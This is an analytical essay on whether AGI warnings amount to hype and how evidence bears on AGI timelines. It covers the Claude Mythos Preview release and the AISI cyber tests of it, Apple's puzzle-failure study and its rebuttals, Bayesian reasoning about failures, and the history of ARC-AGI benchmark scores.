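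Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing sceptic about language models, thinks even sincere warnings have worked as advertising. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* (2026), he argues that people who wanted to slow AI down by announcing that AGI was near accelerated it instead. He says they gave the companies "essentially free publicity" and helped persuade the White House that language models were vital to the nation. He also fears that nobody will listen when real AGI approaches. He agrees with the people he criticises that society should prepare for it, and says that even ten or twenty years would not be long.

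Marcus is writing about the effect of the warnings, so showing that they were sincere does not answer him. But he does not measure that effect. Investors could also see how many people were using ChatGPT, and might have spent as much if nobody had mentioned extinction. Marcus himself says only that hype was "perhaps in part" the reason Pete Hegseth, the American defence secretary, pressed Anthropic so hard over military uses of its models. An accurate warning would also have brought the companies publicity, so AGI could still be near even if Marcus is right about the effect.

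### Four things people mean by "hype"

A person who calls a warning hype may mean that the speaker is insincere, that the speaker gains from it, that it is false, or that it distracts from present harms. Any of these can be true without the others, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

Showing that a speaker is insincere requires evidence of what the speaker believes, such as private messages that contradict the public warning, and outsiders seldom have it. *AGI Hype*, an essay on what the industry gains from talk of AGI, concedes that critics can analyse incentives but cannot prove intentions. A speaker's conduct is sometimes informative. Some critics have accused Elon Musk of raising fears about AI to increase sales, and *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) replies that he donated $10 million to keep AI beneficial two years before anyone made that accusation. The donation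 is some evidence that his warnings were sincere, but it is less conclusive than the survey suggests, because $10 million is a small sum for someone as rich as Musk. His decision to build AI himself does not prove he was insincere either, since someone who expects rivals to build it anyway may think it safer to take part.

A gain is easier to document, but it has to be more than the speaker would have gained by staying silent. *AGI Hype* makes this comparison for regulation. It argues that if legislators write rules for AGI and AGI never arrives, companies can sell ordinary AI under loose rules, whereas rules for ordinary AI would confront them with demands about copyright, transparency and concentrated power. On this reasoning, even a company that doubts AGI will arrive benefits when legislators worry about it. This assumes that attention to AGI rules comes at the expense of rules for ordinary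 AI, but a single law, such as one requiring safety tests, could cover both.

One reader of the essay replied that discovering a commercial motive behind AGI forecasts would not change his belief that AGI is imminent. That is reasonable if he formed the belief from other evidence. Someone who relied on the companies' word should become less confident, because companies with a commercial motive might issue the same warnings even if AGI were not near.

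To show that a warning is false, a critic needs evidence about the technology or how people use it, not about the motives of whoever gave the warning. The warning about GPT-2 was hard to refute because OpenAI said only that people could misuse the model, not how many would or how soon.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) directly tested the claim about distraction in three survey experiments, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. Between February and June 2024, they recruited 10,800 people online, 9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. Some participants read five news headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read five about its immediate harms or five about its benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times,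 so that they would differ in subject but not in style. Across the three experiments, participants rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years and how serious they would be.

Headlines about existential threats made people rate AI as more capable of causing an existential catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. The best evidence of a reduction came from the second experiment, in which people who had read about existential threats rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but this fell just short of statistical significance after a correction for the number of hypotheses. In the third and largest experiment, the difference was 0.11 points in the opposite direction and could easily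 have been chance. Even people who had just read about existential threats thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

These results are good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make people forget about bias, misinformation or lost jobs. They are weaker evidence about what researchers choose to study, which worries Vinsel, or what governments do, which worries Marcus. A parliament might spend its time on extinction and neglect hiring software even if voters were as worried about that software as before. Testing this would require comparing hearings, research grants and news coverage before and after the warnings.

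### Anthropic holds back Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases Claude Mythos Preview with Cybersecurity Capabilities but Withholds Public Access* (2026) reported that the company withheld the model from the public and gave access to a consortium called Project Glasswing, whose members included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. WaveSpeedAI's vendor blog quotes Anthropic as saying it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available but hoped to eventually let its users deploy models of that class safely.

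Anthropic's stated reason was that the model was "strikingly capable" of finding and exploiting weaknesses in existing software. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* explains that the consortium was meant to better protect existing code against such abilities. Anthropic also published a 244-page description of the model, its first for a model it was not selling to the public.

Anthropic continued to restrict access to later models of this class. It says on the pages accompanying *Claude Mythos 5.2* that Mythos 5 was available only to a small group of vetted partners "given its capabilities", and that access to Mythos 5.1 was still limited. It also extended Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations.

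The analogy with responsible disclosure, which EFF had rejected for GPT-2, fits Mythos Preview much better. The maker of a browser or an operating system can repair its flaws, and several such makers belonged to the consortium. Giving them the model first could therefore reduce the harm that others might do with a similar model later. The benefit depends on whether the makers repair the flaws before attackers get an equally capable model.

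Even so, critics again called the warning marketing. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reported in June that sceptics thought Anthropic was exaggerating. Some pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 performed about as well as Mythos Preview on a range of cybersecurity tests and had launched without causing a catastrophe. *Mythos or mirage* (Jowers, 2026), written for a company that sells security services, advised security architects to "look past the marketing".

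There is evidence that the restricted release helped sales. On the day of the announcement, Google told its cloud customers that a select group of them could use Mythos Preview. Gerstenhaber (2026), a Google vice president, presented this as a sign of Google's commitment to offering the leading laboratories' models. Scarcity can make a product more attractive, and Anthropic's other models may have benefited from the attention. But Anthropic also gave up sales to everyone outside the programme, and Epoch AI puts the size of the security initiative at more than $100 million. Outsiders can't calculate from these facts whether Anthropic gained financially overall, and knowing that wouldn't help them judge how well the model could attack a computer network.

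### The British tests

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, had early access to Mythos Preview and tested that ability. It had been running cybersecurity tests on AI models since 2023, so it could compare the new model with older ones on the same tasks, as the law firm Stephenson Harwood pointed out. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* called the model "a step up over previous frontier models", at a time when such models were already improving rapidly.

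The institute used two kinds of test. In "capture the flag" exercises, the model has to break into a deliberately vulnerable system and retrieve hidden text. Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of the expert-level exercises, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*. The other test was a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. Mythos Preview took over the whole network in 3 of 10 attempts, the first model to do so. Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that a newer version took over the network in 6 of 10 attempts in May. It also completed a second simulation, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

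Commentators disagreed about what the April results meant for Anthropic. Willison (2026), in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, said that they supported the company's claim that Mythos Preview is exceptionally good at finding vulnerabilities. Quinn wrote that it was still unclear whether the model was the fundamental threat Anthropic described. Both can be right, because the tests support the claim that Mythos Preview was better than earlier models at attacking computer systems, but the simulated networks had no active defenders or security monitoring. The institute therefore could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended company.

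Some sceptics read too much into this limitation. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits* concluded that the model "can't reliably execute autonomous attacks on hardened networks", but a simulation without defenders can't show whether it can.

The comparison with GPT-5.5 is also weaker evidence of exaggeration than it looks. If another company's model did as well on many of the same tests, Anthropic was not the only company with the ability, and holding Mythos Preview back could protect the public for only a short time. But similar results from two companies give more reason to believe that the ability is real. Like the quiet forums of 2019, the lack of a catastrophe by June is weak evidence that the danger was small, because attackers may need time to use a new tool and the most skilled ones try to avoid notice.

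### What outsiders could check in 2019 and in 2026

In February 2019, outsiders could read OpenAI's paper, try the small model and look at samples OpenAI had chosen. In May, the company added a large set of outputs from all four sizes of the model, and by the summer researchers with modest resources had built copies. Outsiders could therefore find out fairly quickly how well GPT-2 wrote. It was much harder for them to check whether anyone would use the model to do harm, which was the disputed part of the warning. OpenAI did most of the published monitoring itself and could not see the most capable attackers.

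Outsiders had no small version of Mythos Preview to try in April 2026, and few organisations could have afforded to build a copy, so they had to rely more on other people's word. But Anthropic had made a more specific claim, about what its model could do to software, and a government body with no product to sell tested a closely related ability. That body could have reported that Mythos Preview was no better than older models, so its result is much better evidence than Anthropic's announcement.

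The institute still depended on Anthropic for access to the model before release, and readers who distrust both of them cannot repeat the tests. The institute also did not examine whether Anthropic was sincere, whether it profited or whether the restricted release made anyone safer. Its results give a sceptic reason to take Anthropic's claims about what an existing model can do more seriously. They give much less reason to believe the company's forecasts about AGI, because a model can be very good at breaking into networks and still be unable to do most other intellectual work.

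## Apple's puzzle experiment of 2025: model failures as evidence against near AGI

People who doubt that AGI is near often point to things that AI models cannot do. For example, in *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) at Apple gave leading models four old puzzles and found that their accuracy fell to zero once the puzzles grew large enough. The press covered the paper within days of its release in June. According to *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025), the coverage included a Guardian article by Gary Marcus on billion-dollar AIs that "break down over puzzles a child can do" and a Wall Street Journal article headlined "Why Superintelligent AI Isn't Taking Over Anytime Soon".

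Shojaee and colleagues studied puzzles and gave no date for AGI. Drawing a conclusion about AGI's timing from their results requires several more inferences, which can be wrong even if the experiment was sound.

### Four puzzles of adjustable difficulty

The experiment tested reasoning models, which are language models that write out a long stretch of working, which their makers call "thinking", before they answer. Companies often advertise these models with scores on mathematics tests, but a model may have seen the questions in training. Shojaee and colleagues had some reason to suspect this. On the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for school students, people did better in 2025 than in 2024, but the models did worse. The 2025 questions were newer, so they were less likely to be in the models' training data. The experiment used puzzles because researchers can make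 a puzzle harder in small steps without changing its rules, and a simulator can check every move.

In the Tower of Hanoi, *n* disks of different sizes sit on the first of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom. The player has to move them all to the third peg, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. To free the largest disk, the player must first move the other *n* − 1 disks to the middle peg. The player then moves the largest disk across and moves the *n* − 1 disks on top of it. If M(n) is the smallest number of moves, then

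M(n) = 2 × M(n − 1) + 1, with M(1) = 1

Solving the Tower of Hanoi with n disks takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, so three disks need 7 moves and ten need 1,023. The method is the same for both, so someone who understands it needs only patience and care to solve the larger puzzle.

In Checker Jumping, equal numbers of red and blue checkers swap sides along a row with one empty space. With four of each colour, this takes 24 moves. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks by moving only the top block of a stack.

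Shojaee and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without thinking, and DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, with DeepSeek-V3, a non-reasoning model built on the same base. They also measured the accuracy of OpenAI's o3-mini and a smaller version of R1. They analysed 25 attempts by each model at each puzzle size. The Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per attempt. An attempt counted as correct only if every move was legal and the last one completed the puzzle.

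On the smallest puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, but both kinds scored zero on the largest. In the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks.

The length of a solution did not predict which puzzles a model would fail. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking almost always solved the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the training data included fewer of the larger river puzzles because they are scarcer on the web. The reasoning models also used fewer tokens for thinking as the puzzles approached the size at which accuracy collapsed, although they had plenty left.

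In a further test, the researchers added a solution method to the prompt. The models' accuracy still collapsed at roughly the same puzzle sizes in the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping, which surprised many readers because following a method should be much easier than inventing one. For Checker Jumping, however, the method was to try each legal move in turn and back up from dead ends, so a model still had to search for the solution. The Tower of Hanoi method led straight to the answer, but following it requires keeping track of many unfinished steps at once.

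### Impossible crossings, output limits and programs

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) is a rebuttal dated 10 June. Lawsen credited Anthropic's model Claude Opus with most of the writing. Its most damaging objection was that some of the River Crossing puzzles have no solution. Under the rules, six or more pairs cannot cross in a boat that holds three people, but Shojaee and colleagues had marked models as failing when they didn't solve these puzzles.

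In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the puzzles with six or more pairs, explaining that these need a boat that holds four, which changes the nature of the puzzle. They noted that the models' accuracy had mostly collapsed by three pairs, where an 11-move solution exists. This answers the objection to the main finding, but the paper still should not have included impossible puzzles.

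Lawsen also argued that the models' output limits were too low for the longer solutions. At about ten tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens is enough for the 4,095 moves that 12 disks require, but not for the 8,191 that 13 require. Shojaee and colleagues removed puzzles with more than 12 disks from the revised version. The limit cannot explain a collapse at eight disks, where the full solution takes only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen conceded that most models collapsed well before they reached the limit, but replied that models cut long answers short even when they have tokens left, as when one wrote, "The pattern continues, but to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here."

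Some models evidently stop early to save space, but that does not fit the errors that Shojaee and colleagues recorded. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 or 50 of 255. Stopping early would leave the list of moves unfinished rather than produce an illegal move a fifth of the way through.

Lawsen then asked several models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks, which takes 32,767 moves. He reported "very high accuracy" for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5, but said he ran too few trials for a solid statistical result. Shojaee and colleagues answered that programs for these puzzles are well known and probably in the training data, so a model could reproduce one without understanding it. They compared the models to a student who objects to doing integrals by hand in an exam because software can do them.

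Whether the test should allow programs depends on what it is meant to measure. Forbidding them makes sense for finding out what a language model can work out by itself. But a forecast of AGI is about when AI will be able to do most intellectual work, and people use computers for that work, as will any AI that replaces them. Lawsen's version of the test, which allows programs, is therefore more relevant to the forecast, though producing a textbook program is weak evidence of ability for either purpose.

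### How small errors produce a collapse

A model that makes rare mistakes at a constant rate would show much the same sudden fall to zero as a model that stops understanding the puzzle beyond a certain size. If a model gets each move right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it completes a puzzle of *L* moves with probability p^L. The table shows this probability for the Tower of Hanoi at two invented values of *p*.

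| Disks | Moves | Chance of a perfect solution if 99% of moves are right | Chance if 99.9% are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | under 0.01% | 36% |
| 11 | 2,047 | under 0.01% | 13% |
| 12 | 4,095 | under 0.01% | 2% |

The model in the third column usually solves the Tower of Hanoi with five disks but usually fails with eight, even though its accuracy on each move is the same. The table also shows how the puzzle can understate progress. Each extra disk doubles the number of moves, so a model that makes a tenth as many mistakes gets only about three disks further.

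Constant random error cannot fully explain the failures. Shojaee and colleagues reran DeepSeek-R1 without randomness in its choice of words, and it still collapsed at eight disks, so at some point its most probable continuation was wrong. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also tended to make its first mistake earlier with 12 disks than with ten, which a constant error rate would not be expected to cause.

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues at the Spanish National Research Council tested the output-limit objection by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position it had reached. They ran ten trials for each number of disks, and the model still failed consistently from about eight disks upward. They concluded that the difficulty comes from the puzzle's structure, not the length of the answer. Their result is evidence against output length as the explanation, but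 solving eight disks still takes at least 255 correct moves, so a low error rate per move could have produced the same failures.

Their other Tower of Hanoi test is better evidence of a deeper problem. When two copies of the model took turns, they began to struggle at only four disks. In most trials they made no illegal moves but shuffled the disks back and forth without getting closer to the goal. That behaviour looks like an inability to keep to a plan, and occasional slips do not explain it.

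The results for River Crossing were very different. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable puzzles, and Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably took 100 pairs across in a boat for four. It also had little trouble with a boat for two, which the models Apple tested had failed to use to get three pairs across. It struggled most with five pairs and a boat for three, where very few sequences of moves work. Larger puzzles are therefore not always harder, and at least one of the failures Apple reported was not shared by every reasoning model available that summer.

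*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) showed how much of the difficulty of the Tower of Hanoi comes from accumulated mistakes. The researchers used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without a thinking mode, to solve the puzzle with 20 disks. That takes 1,048,575 moves, and the system made every one correctly. In each request, they gave the model the general strategy, the current position and the previous move, and asked only for the next move and the resulting position. Their software discarded answers that were too long or badly formatted, since those were more often wrong, and repeated the request until one answer was three votes ahead of every other.

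If the model is right with probability *p* and the wrong answers all agree with each other, which is the worst case, the chance that a wrong move gets *k* votes ahead first is

(1 − p)^k / [p^k + (1 − p)^k]

With *p* = 0.999 and *k* = 3, the chance of a wrong move at any one step is about one in a billion, so the chance of a wrong move anywhere in the puzzle is about 0.1%. Without voting, a model with the same error rate would have almost no chance of finishing. The formula assumes that mistakes are independent, which was not entirely true, and one step took 18 rounds of voting.

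Meyerson and colleagues showed that even a small model can carry out a very long known procedure if other software catches its mistakes. Their experiment does not show that a model can plan an unfamiliar task, because they supplied the strategy and divided the work into steps themselves. Models therefore seem to have trouble mainly with following a great many steps without a check. Shojaee and colleagues had drawn a broader conclusion from models' failures with a supplied method, which was that models have trouble following logical steps.

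Tests of newer models have had mixed results. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3.0 Pro succeed on Blocks World tasks, and that the newer model's reasoning grows in proportion to the length of the plan instead of shrinking. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested six models on nine kinds of puzzle and still found that performance collapsed, but at different puzzle sizes for different models. GPT-5 Pro succeeded in about 80% of its attempts overall, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the models Apple originally tested, did much worse.

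The results of Utsho and colleagues call for some caution. They counted any departure from the required answer format as a failure, which may help explain why most of the models failed even the easiest Sudoku. They also defined the collapse point as the size at which accuracy falls fastest, but even a gradual decline has such a point.

### The argument from failure to distance

In its strongest form, the sceptical argument does not depend on any one puzzle:

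1. The failures of today's models show that they lack an ability that AGI requires.
2. More data and more computing will not give models of the same kind that ability.
3. Somebody will therefore have to discover how to supply it, and nobody can schedule a discovery.
4. So nobody has good grounds for saying that AGI will arrive within a few years.

Marcus thinks the missing ability is generalisation beyond the training data. He argued in *The Algebraic Mind* (2001), which Shojaee and colleagues cite, that neural networks handle new cases well when these resemble their training examples, but do not reliably learn rules they can apply to any case. On this view, a model that solves five disks and fails at ten has learned what short solutions look like without learning the rule. Marcus wants to combine neural networks with older methods that manipulate symbols by explicit rules. He still thinks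 society should prepare for AGI.

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, says that language models have no adequate model of the world. They learn from text which words tend to follow which, and he thinks this does not teach them to predict the effects of actions, which children learn by watching and handling objects. He favours systems that learn from video and other sensory data. He has also argued that if every word has some chance of taking an answer off course, a long enough answer will almost certainly go wrong, which is similar to the reasoning behind the table above. Meyerson and colleagues' result does not affect his first argument, but it weakens the second, at least for tasks that people can divide into steps small enough to check.

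Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later led AI development at Tesla, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away. One of his reasons was that models lack continual learning. Explaining something to a model does not change the model itself, so a user may have to repeat the explanation the next day. An employee with the same limitation would not be much use. Karpathy considers the remaining problems difficult but solvable, and by giving a rough date he disagrees with anyone who thinks the discoveries cannot be forecast at all.

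The claim that more data and computing will not be enough for AGI has wide support. In March 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) published a report on the future of AI research. According to Landymore, in *Majority of AI Researchers Say Tech Industry Is Pouring Billions*, 76% of respondents to its survey said that "scaling up" current AI approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to lead to AGI. The Decoder reports that 475 people took part, with 67% from academia and 53% from North America. Van der Weij, in *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*, gives the corporate share as 19%.

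The question's wording matters here too. "Current AI approaches" covers more than language models, so the respondents were not judging language models alone. "Scaling up" leaves out new ideas, so a researcher who thought that AGI needed one more idea, and expected someone to have it within two years, would also have answered "unlikely". The question also gave no date. A method can be insufficient by itself and still be most of what is needed, so the answer "unlikely" does not imply the claim in Landymore's headline that the industry is pouring billions into a "dead end".

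Where the respondents work may also have biased their answers. University researchers seldom have the computing power to build the largest models, and some may prefer to believe that progress depends on the kind of work they can do. Company researchers may prefer to believe that it depends on building larger models. The survey also came out before the Apple paper and most of the newer models in the later tests, so it cannot show what the respondents think now.

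### Testing the premises

Failure on the Tower of Hanoi is weak evidence that models lack an ability AGI requires. Few people could recite the 1,023 moves of the ten-disk solution without a mistake, and AGI, as most people define it, only has to match people. But a patient person with pencil and paper could solve the puzzle by checking the position after each move and going back after an error. Shojaee and colleagues found that reasoning models often settled on an early wrong answer to a hard puzzle and never recovered. If models lack something important here, it is probably the ability to notice and correct their own mistakes over a long task, which most intellectual work requires.

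The 11-move river puzzle is better evidence because its length can't explain the failures, but it applies only to the models that failed it. Continual learning is a stronger candidate for a missing ability than anything in the Apple paper, since nearly every job requires people to learn from recent experience.

The later tests count somewhat against the claim that more data and computing will not help. If progress required a major discovery, newer models should have failed at about the same puzzle sizes as the old ones, and GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro often did not. But companies changed their training methods as well as adding computing, and outsiders cannot easily separate the effects. Marcus can also reply that a model that fails at a larger size still has not grasped the general rule, since a person who understands the rule for the Tower of Hanoi can apply it to two more disks without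 any greater mental capacity.

For tasks of ordinary length, Marcus's opponents can answer that if the error rate keeps falling, models will eventually be reliable enough for most work, whether or not they ever learn the rule in his sense. That answer fails for an ability that is missing altogether, because a model that does not learn from experience at all will not start doing so as its accuracy improves.

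It is true that nobody can schedule a discovery, but this is weaker evidence against near-term AGI than people often want it to be, because a discovery next year can't be ruled out either. Rutherford, for example, wrongly dismissed atomic power. Reasoning models are themselves a recent change of method. OpenAI introduced o1, the first well-known one, only nine months before the Apple paper.

The four-step argument therefore gives equally good reason to reject confident forecasts that AGI will arrive by 2028 and confident forecasts that it won't. Someone who wants to conclude that AGI is far off has to add that discoveries of this kind usually take a long time, even when many well-funded laboratories are looking for them. That may be true, but puzzle results can't establish it. A sceptic can also expect slow change because businesses are slow to adopt new technology, but that argument would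 hold even if the models had solved every puzzle.

### How far a failure should move an estimate

Bayes' rule shows why even a sound experiment like Apple's may justify only a small change of mind. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a reader gives a 20% chance to AGI arriving within five years. Models would presumably still fail at many things a year or two before AGI, so the reader puts the probability of a failure like the one Apple found at 80% if AGI is near and 95% if it is not.

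In 1,000 such situations, AGI is near in 200, and the models fail in 160 of those. They also fail in 760 of the other 800. AGI is therefore near in 160 of the 920 situations where the models fail, so the failure should lower the reader's estimate from 20% to about 17%.

If the models had solved every puzzle, the same reader should have changed their estimate much more, raising it from 20% to 50%, because that result would occur in 40 of the situations where AGI is near and 40 where it is not. A result that almost everyone expected carries little information. Marcus had predicted failures of this kind for decades, so he should have learned less from the Apple paper than a reader who expected the models to succeed.

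Ten independent failures, each with the same two probabilities, would lower the reader's estimate from 20% to about 4%. But the four puzzles all require long lists of perfect moves and were given to the same few models, so they do not count as four independent failures. If accumulated mistakes caused most of the failures, the four together are closer to one piece of evidence.

A single failure would be strong evidence against near-term AGI if it were unlikely to happen with AGI near. For example, a reader might give near-term AGI a 20% chance and think that models would fail a certain test with a probability of 30% if AGI were near and 90% if it were not. A failure would then lower the reader's estimate to about 8%.

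Such a test would have to involve a skill that most intellectual work requires and ordinary people find easy. Models would have to keep failing it even when they could use a computer, take notes and check their work, as a person would. The failure would also have to last through several generations of models while companies spent heavily on fixing it, because a weakness that nobody has tried to fix may disappear quickly once somebody does. Researchers have given the ARC-AGI puzzles to successive generations of models, which provides a record of whether failures on them last.

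An inability to learn on the job could meet all these conditions. Suppose companies worked on continual learning for five years with far more computing power, and their best models still could not do in their second month on a job what a new employee learns to do in the first. That would be much better evidence that AGI is distant than a failure to move ten disks. The result would persuade people on both sides only if they had agreed beforehand on the job, the tools the model could use and what counted as having learned it.

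## The ARC-AGI tests: how long particular failures lasted

The ARC-AGI tests are three sets of puzzles that untrained people could solve when the best AI models could not. The AI researcher François Chollet published the first set in 2019. ARC Prize, a foundation he started with Mike Knoop, added a second in March 2025 and a third in March 2026. The foundation tests leading models as companies release them, so its records show how long models kept failing each set.

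### Tasks that no model had practised

Chollet thought AI's best-known victories measured the wrong thing. A program that beats the world's best Go players may have needed millions of practice games and may be unable to learn anything else. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, so to test for it he needed tasks that no model could have practised.

Each task in ARC-AGI-1 shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. In a simple task, the first grids might contain green outlines, some closed and some with a gap, and the second grids might show the same outlines with only the closed ones filled in yellow. People take about 30 seconds per task on average, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on its newest test. The tasks require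 basic ideas about objects and shapes but no language or factual knowledge. Each task has its own rule, so memorised answers are of little use.

Chollet did not present passing the test as proof of AGI. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), he called it a research tool to draw attention to unsolved problems. He proposed a much stricter sign of AGI, that nobody can devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. On this view, a model that passes one ARC test has closed one known gap between people and AI, and others may remain.

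### Scores on the grid puzzles

OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 0% on ARC-AGI-1 in 2020, and its much more capable GPT-4o reached only 5% in 2024. Programs written specially for the puzzles did better. The winner of a 2020 contest scored about 20% by trying huge numbers of combinations of hand-written operations. In 2024 the foundation offered $600,000 for a score of 85%, and entrants raised the record from 33% to 55.5%. The foundation's report on the contest, *ARC Prize 2024* (2024), called the fact that the test remained unbeaten "strong evidence that the solution does not yet exist".

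The foundation published that report on 6 December 2024. On 20 December it announced that a preview of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 had scored 75.7% on tasks the foundation keeps off the web, and 87.5% with about 172 times as much compute.

The result had some weaknesses. ARC Prize put the cost of the higher score at about $4,560 per task, compared with about $5 to pay a person. OpenAI had also trained the model on three-quarters of the public practice tasks, and ARC Prize had no version without that training to compare it with. *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) asks whether o3's success is evidence of intelligence or of a flaw in the test. Chollet quickly changed his mind. He did not think o3 was AGI, but he called it a genuine breakthrough and wrote that "all intuition about AI capabilities will need to get updated".

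Chollet had argued that language models could not recombine what they knew into a new procedure for an unfamiliar task, and that making them bigger would not help. Later results support him, since models without a reasoning mode still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026. Overcoming the failure therefore took a new method, and people who expect AGI to be distant often say the same of today's failures. But OpenAI probably already had that method when the foundation reported that no solution existed.

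ARC-AGI-2 kept the grids but combined several rules in each task, so people need about five minutes per task. Chollet predicted before its release that o3 might score under 30%. In May 2025 the best score was 3.0%. By December, ARC Prize (2025) had verified a score of 37.6% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, while the winner of that year's contest reached 24%. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the tests, also records 54% for a system from the company Poetiq that used Google's Gemini 3 Pro and repeatedly checked and revised its answers. By July 2026 the best score was above 90%.

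### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 replaced the grids with 135 simple video games. The player sees a coloured screen and can press a few keys or click on a square, but nobody explains the controls or how to win, so the player has to work out each game by trying things. One game, for instance, is a maze with guards and moving patrols.

The scoring rewards players who learn in few moves. If a typical successful person needs *h* moves to finish a level and the model needs *a*, the model's score for the level is

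min(1.15, h/a)²

A model that takes twice as many moves as the person scores 25%. One that takes five times as many scores 4%, and the test stops it there. Later levels count for more than early ones. The main test has 55 games, so a model that completed one at a human pace and failed the rest would score about 1.8%.

No leading model managed even that at launch in March 2026, when Claude Opus 4.6 did best with 0.50%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported 0.43% for GPT-5.5 in May. In July the foundation's official scores were 7.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.2% for Claude Opus 5. On 3 September it published a score of 62.7% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. EconoTimes (2026) still cited the September results on 28 October, and ARC Prize (2026) scheduled the results of its yearly contest for 4 December.

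The foundation gave each game to ten members of the public and kept the game if at least two of them finished it. Its statement that people can solve 100% of the games therefore does not mean that a typical person can solve them all. OpenAI, which has an interest in the comparison, used the official records of play to estimate that the average tester scored 48%.

### Two scores on one day

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave two headline scores for the same model, the 62.7% and a 99.9%. OpenAI used the 99.9% in its announcement. The two runs used different harnesses (the software that connects a model to a task), and in these runs the harness determined how much the model could remember.

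The standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface. The model can carry forward notes it writes for itself, but it loses the rest of its reasoning after each move. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, uses memory features the model's maker designed. It keeps the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses a long history into a summary.

OpenAI had objected to the standard harness in July. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again at every move under that harness, and lost its record of the oldest moves as the history grew. Turning on two memory features raised its score on the public practice games from 13.3% to 38.3%. The Decoder reports that Chollet accepted such settings as fair, as long as nobody had developed them for ARC-AGI-3 and every customer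 could use them.

He was stricter about harnesses that people build for particular games. With one such harness from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. Much of the intelligence in the successful run came from the people who wrote the harness.

The standard score is better for comparing models from different companies, but the Provider Adapter score is arguably fairer for comparing models with people, who do not forget their reasoning after each move. Comparing one kind of score with the other is an easy mistake. The Next Web acknowledged in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its launch coverage had compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness.

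### Reading the record

| Test | Early score | Later score | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 0% (GPT-3, 2020) | 75.7% (o3 preview, December 2024) | About four years |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 3.0% (May 2025) | Above 90% (July 2026) | 14 months |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.6, March 2026) | 62.7% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) | Under six months |

A score near zero was a poor predictor of how long scores would stay low. Language models made almost no progress on ARC-AGI-1 for four years, then solved most of it within months. GPT-5.5 did no better on ARC-AGI-3 in May 2026 than the best model had in March, so anyone who extended that trend would have expected a long wait before scores rose.

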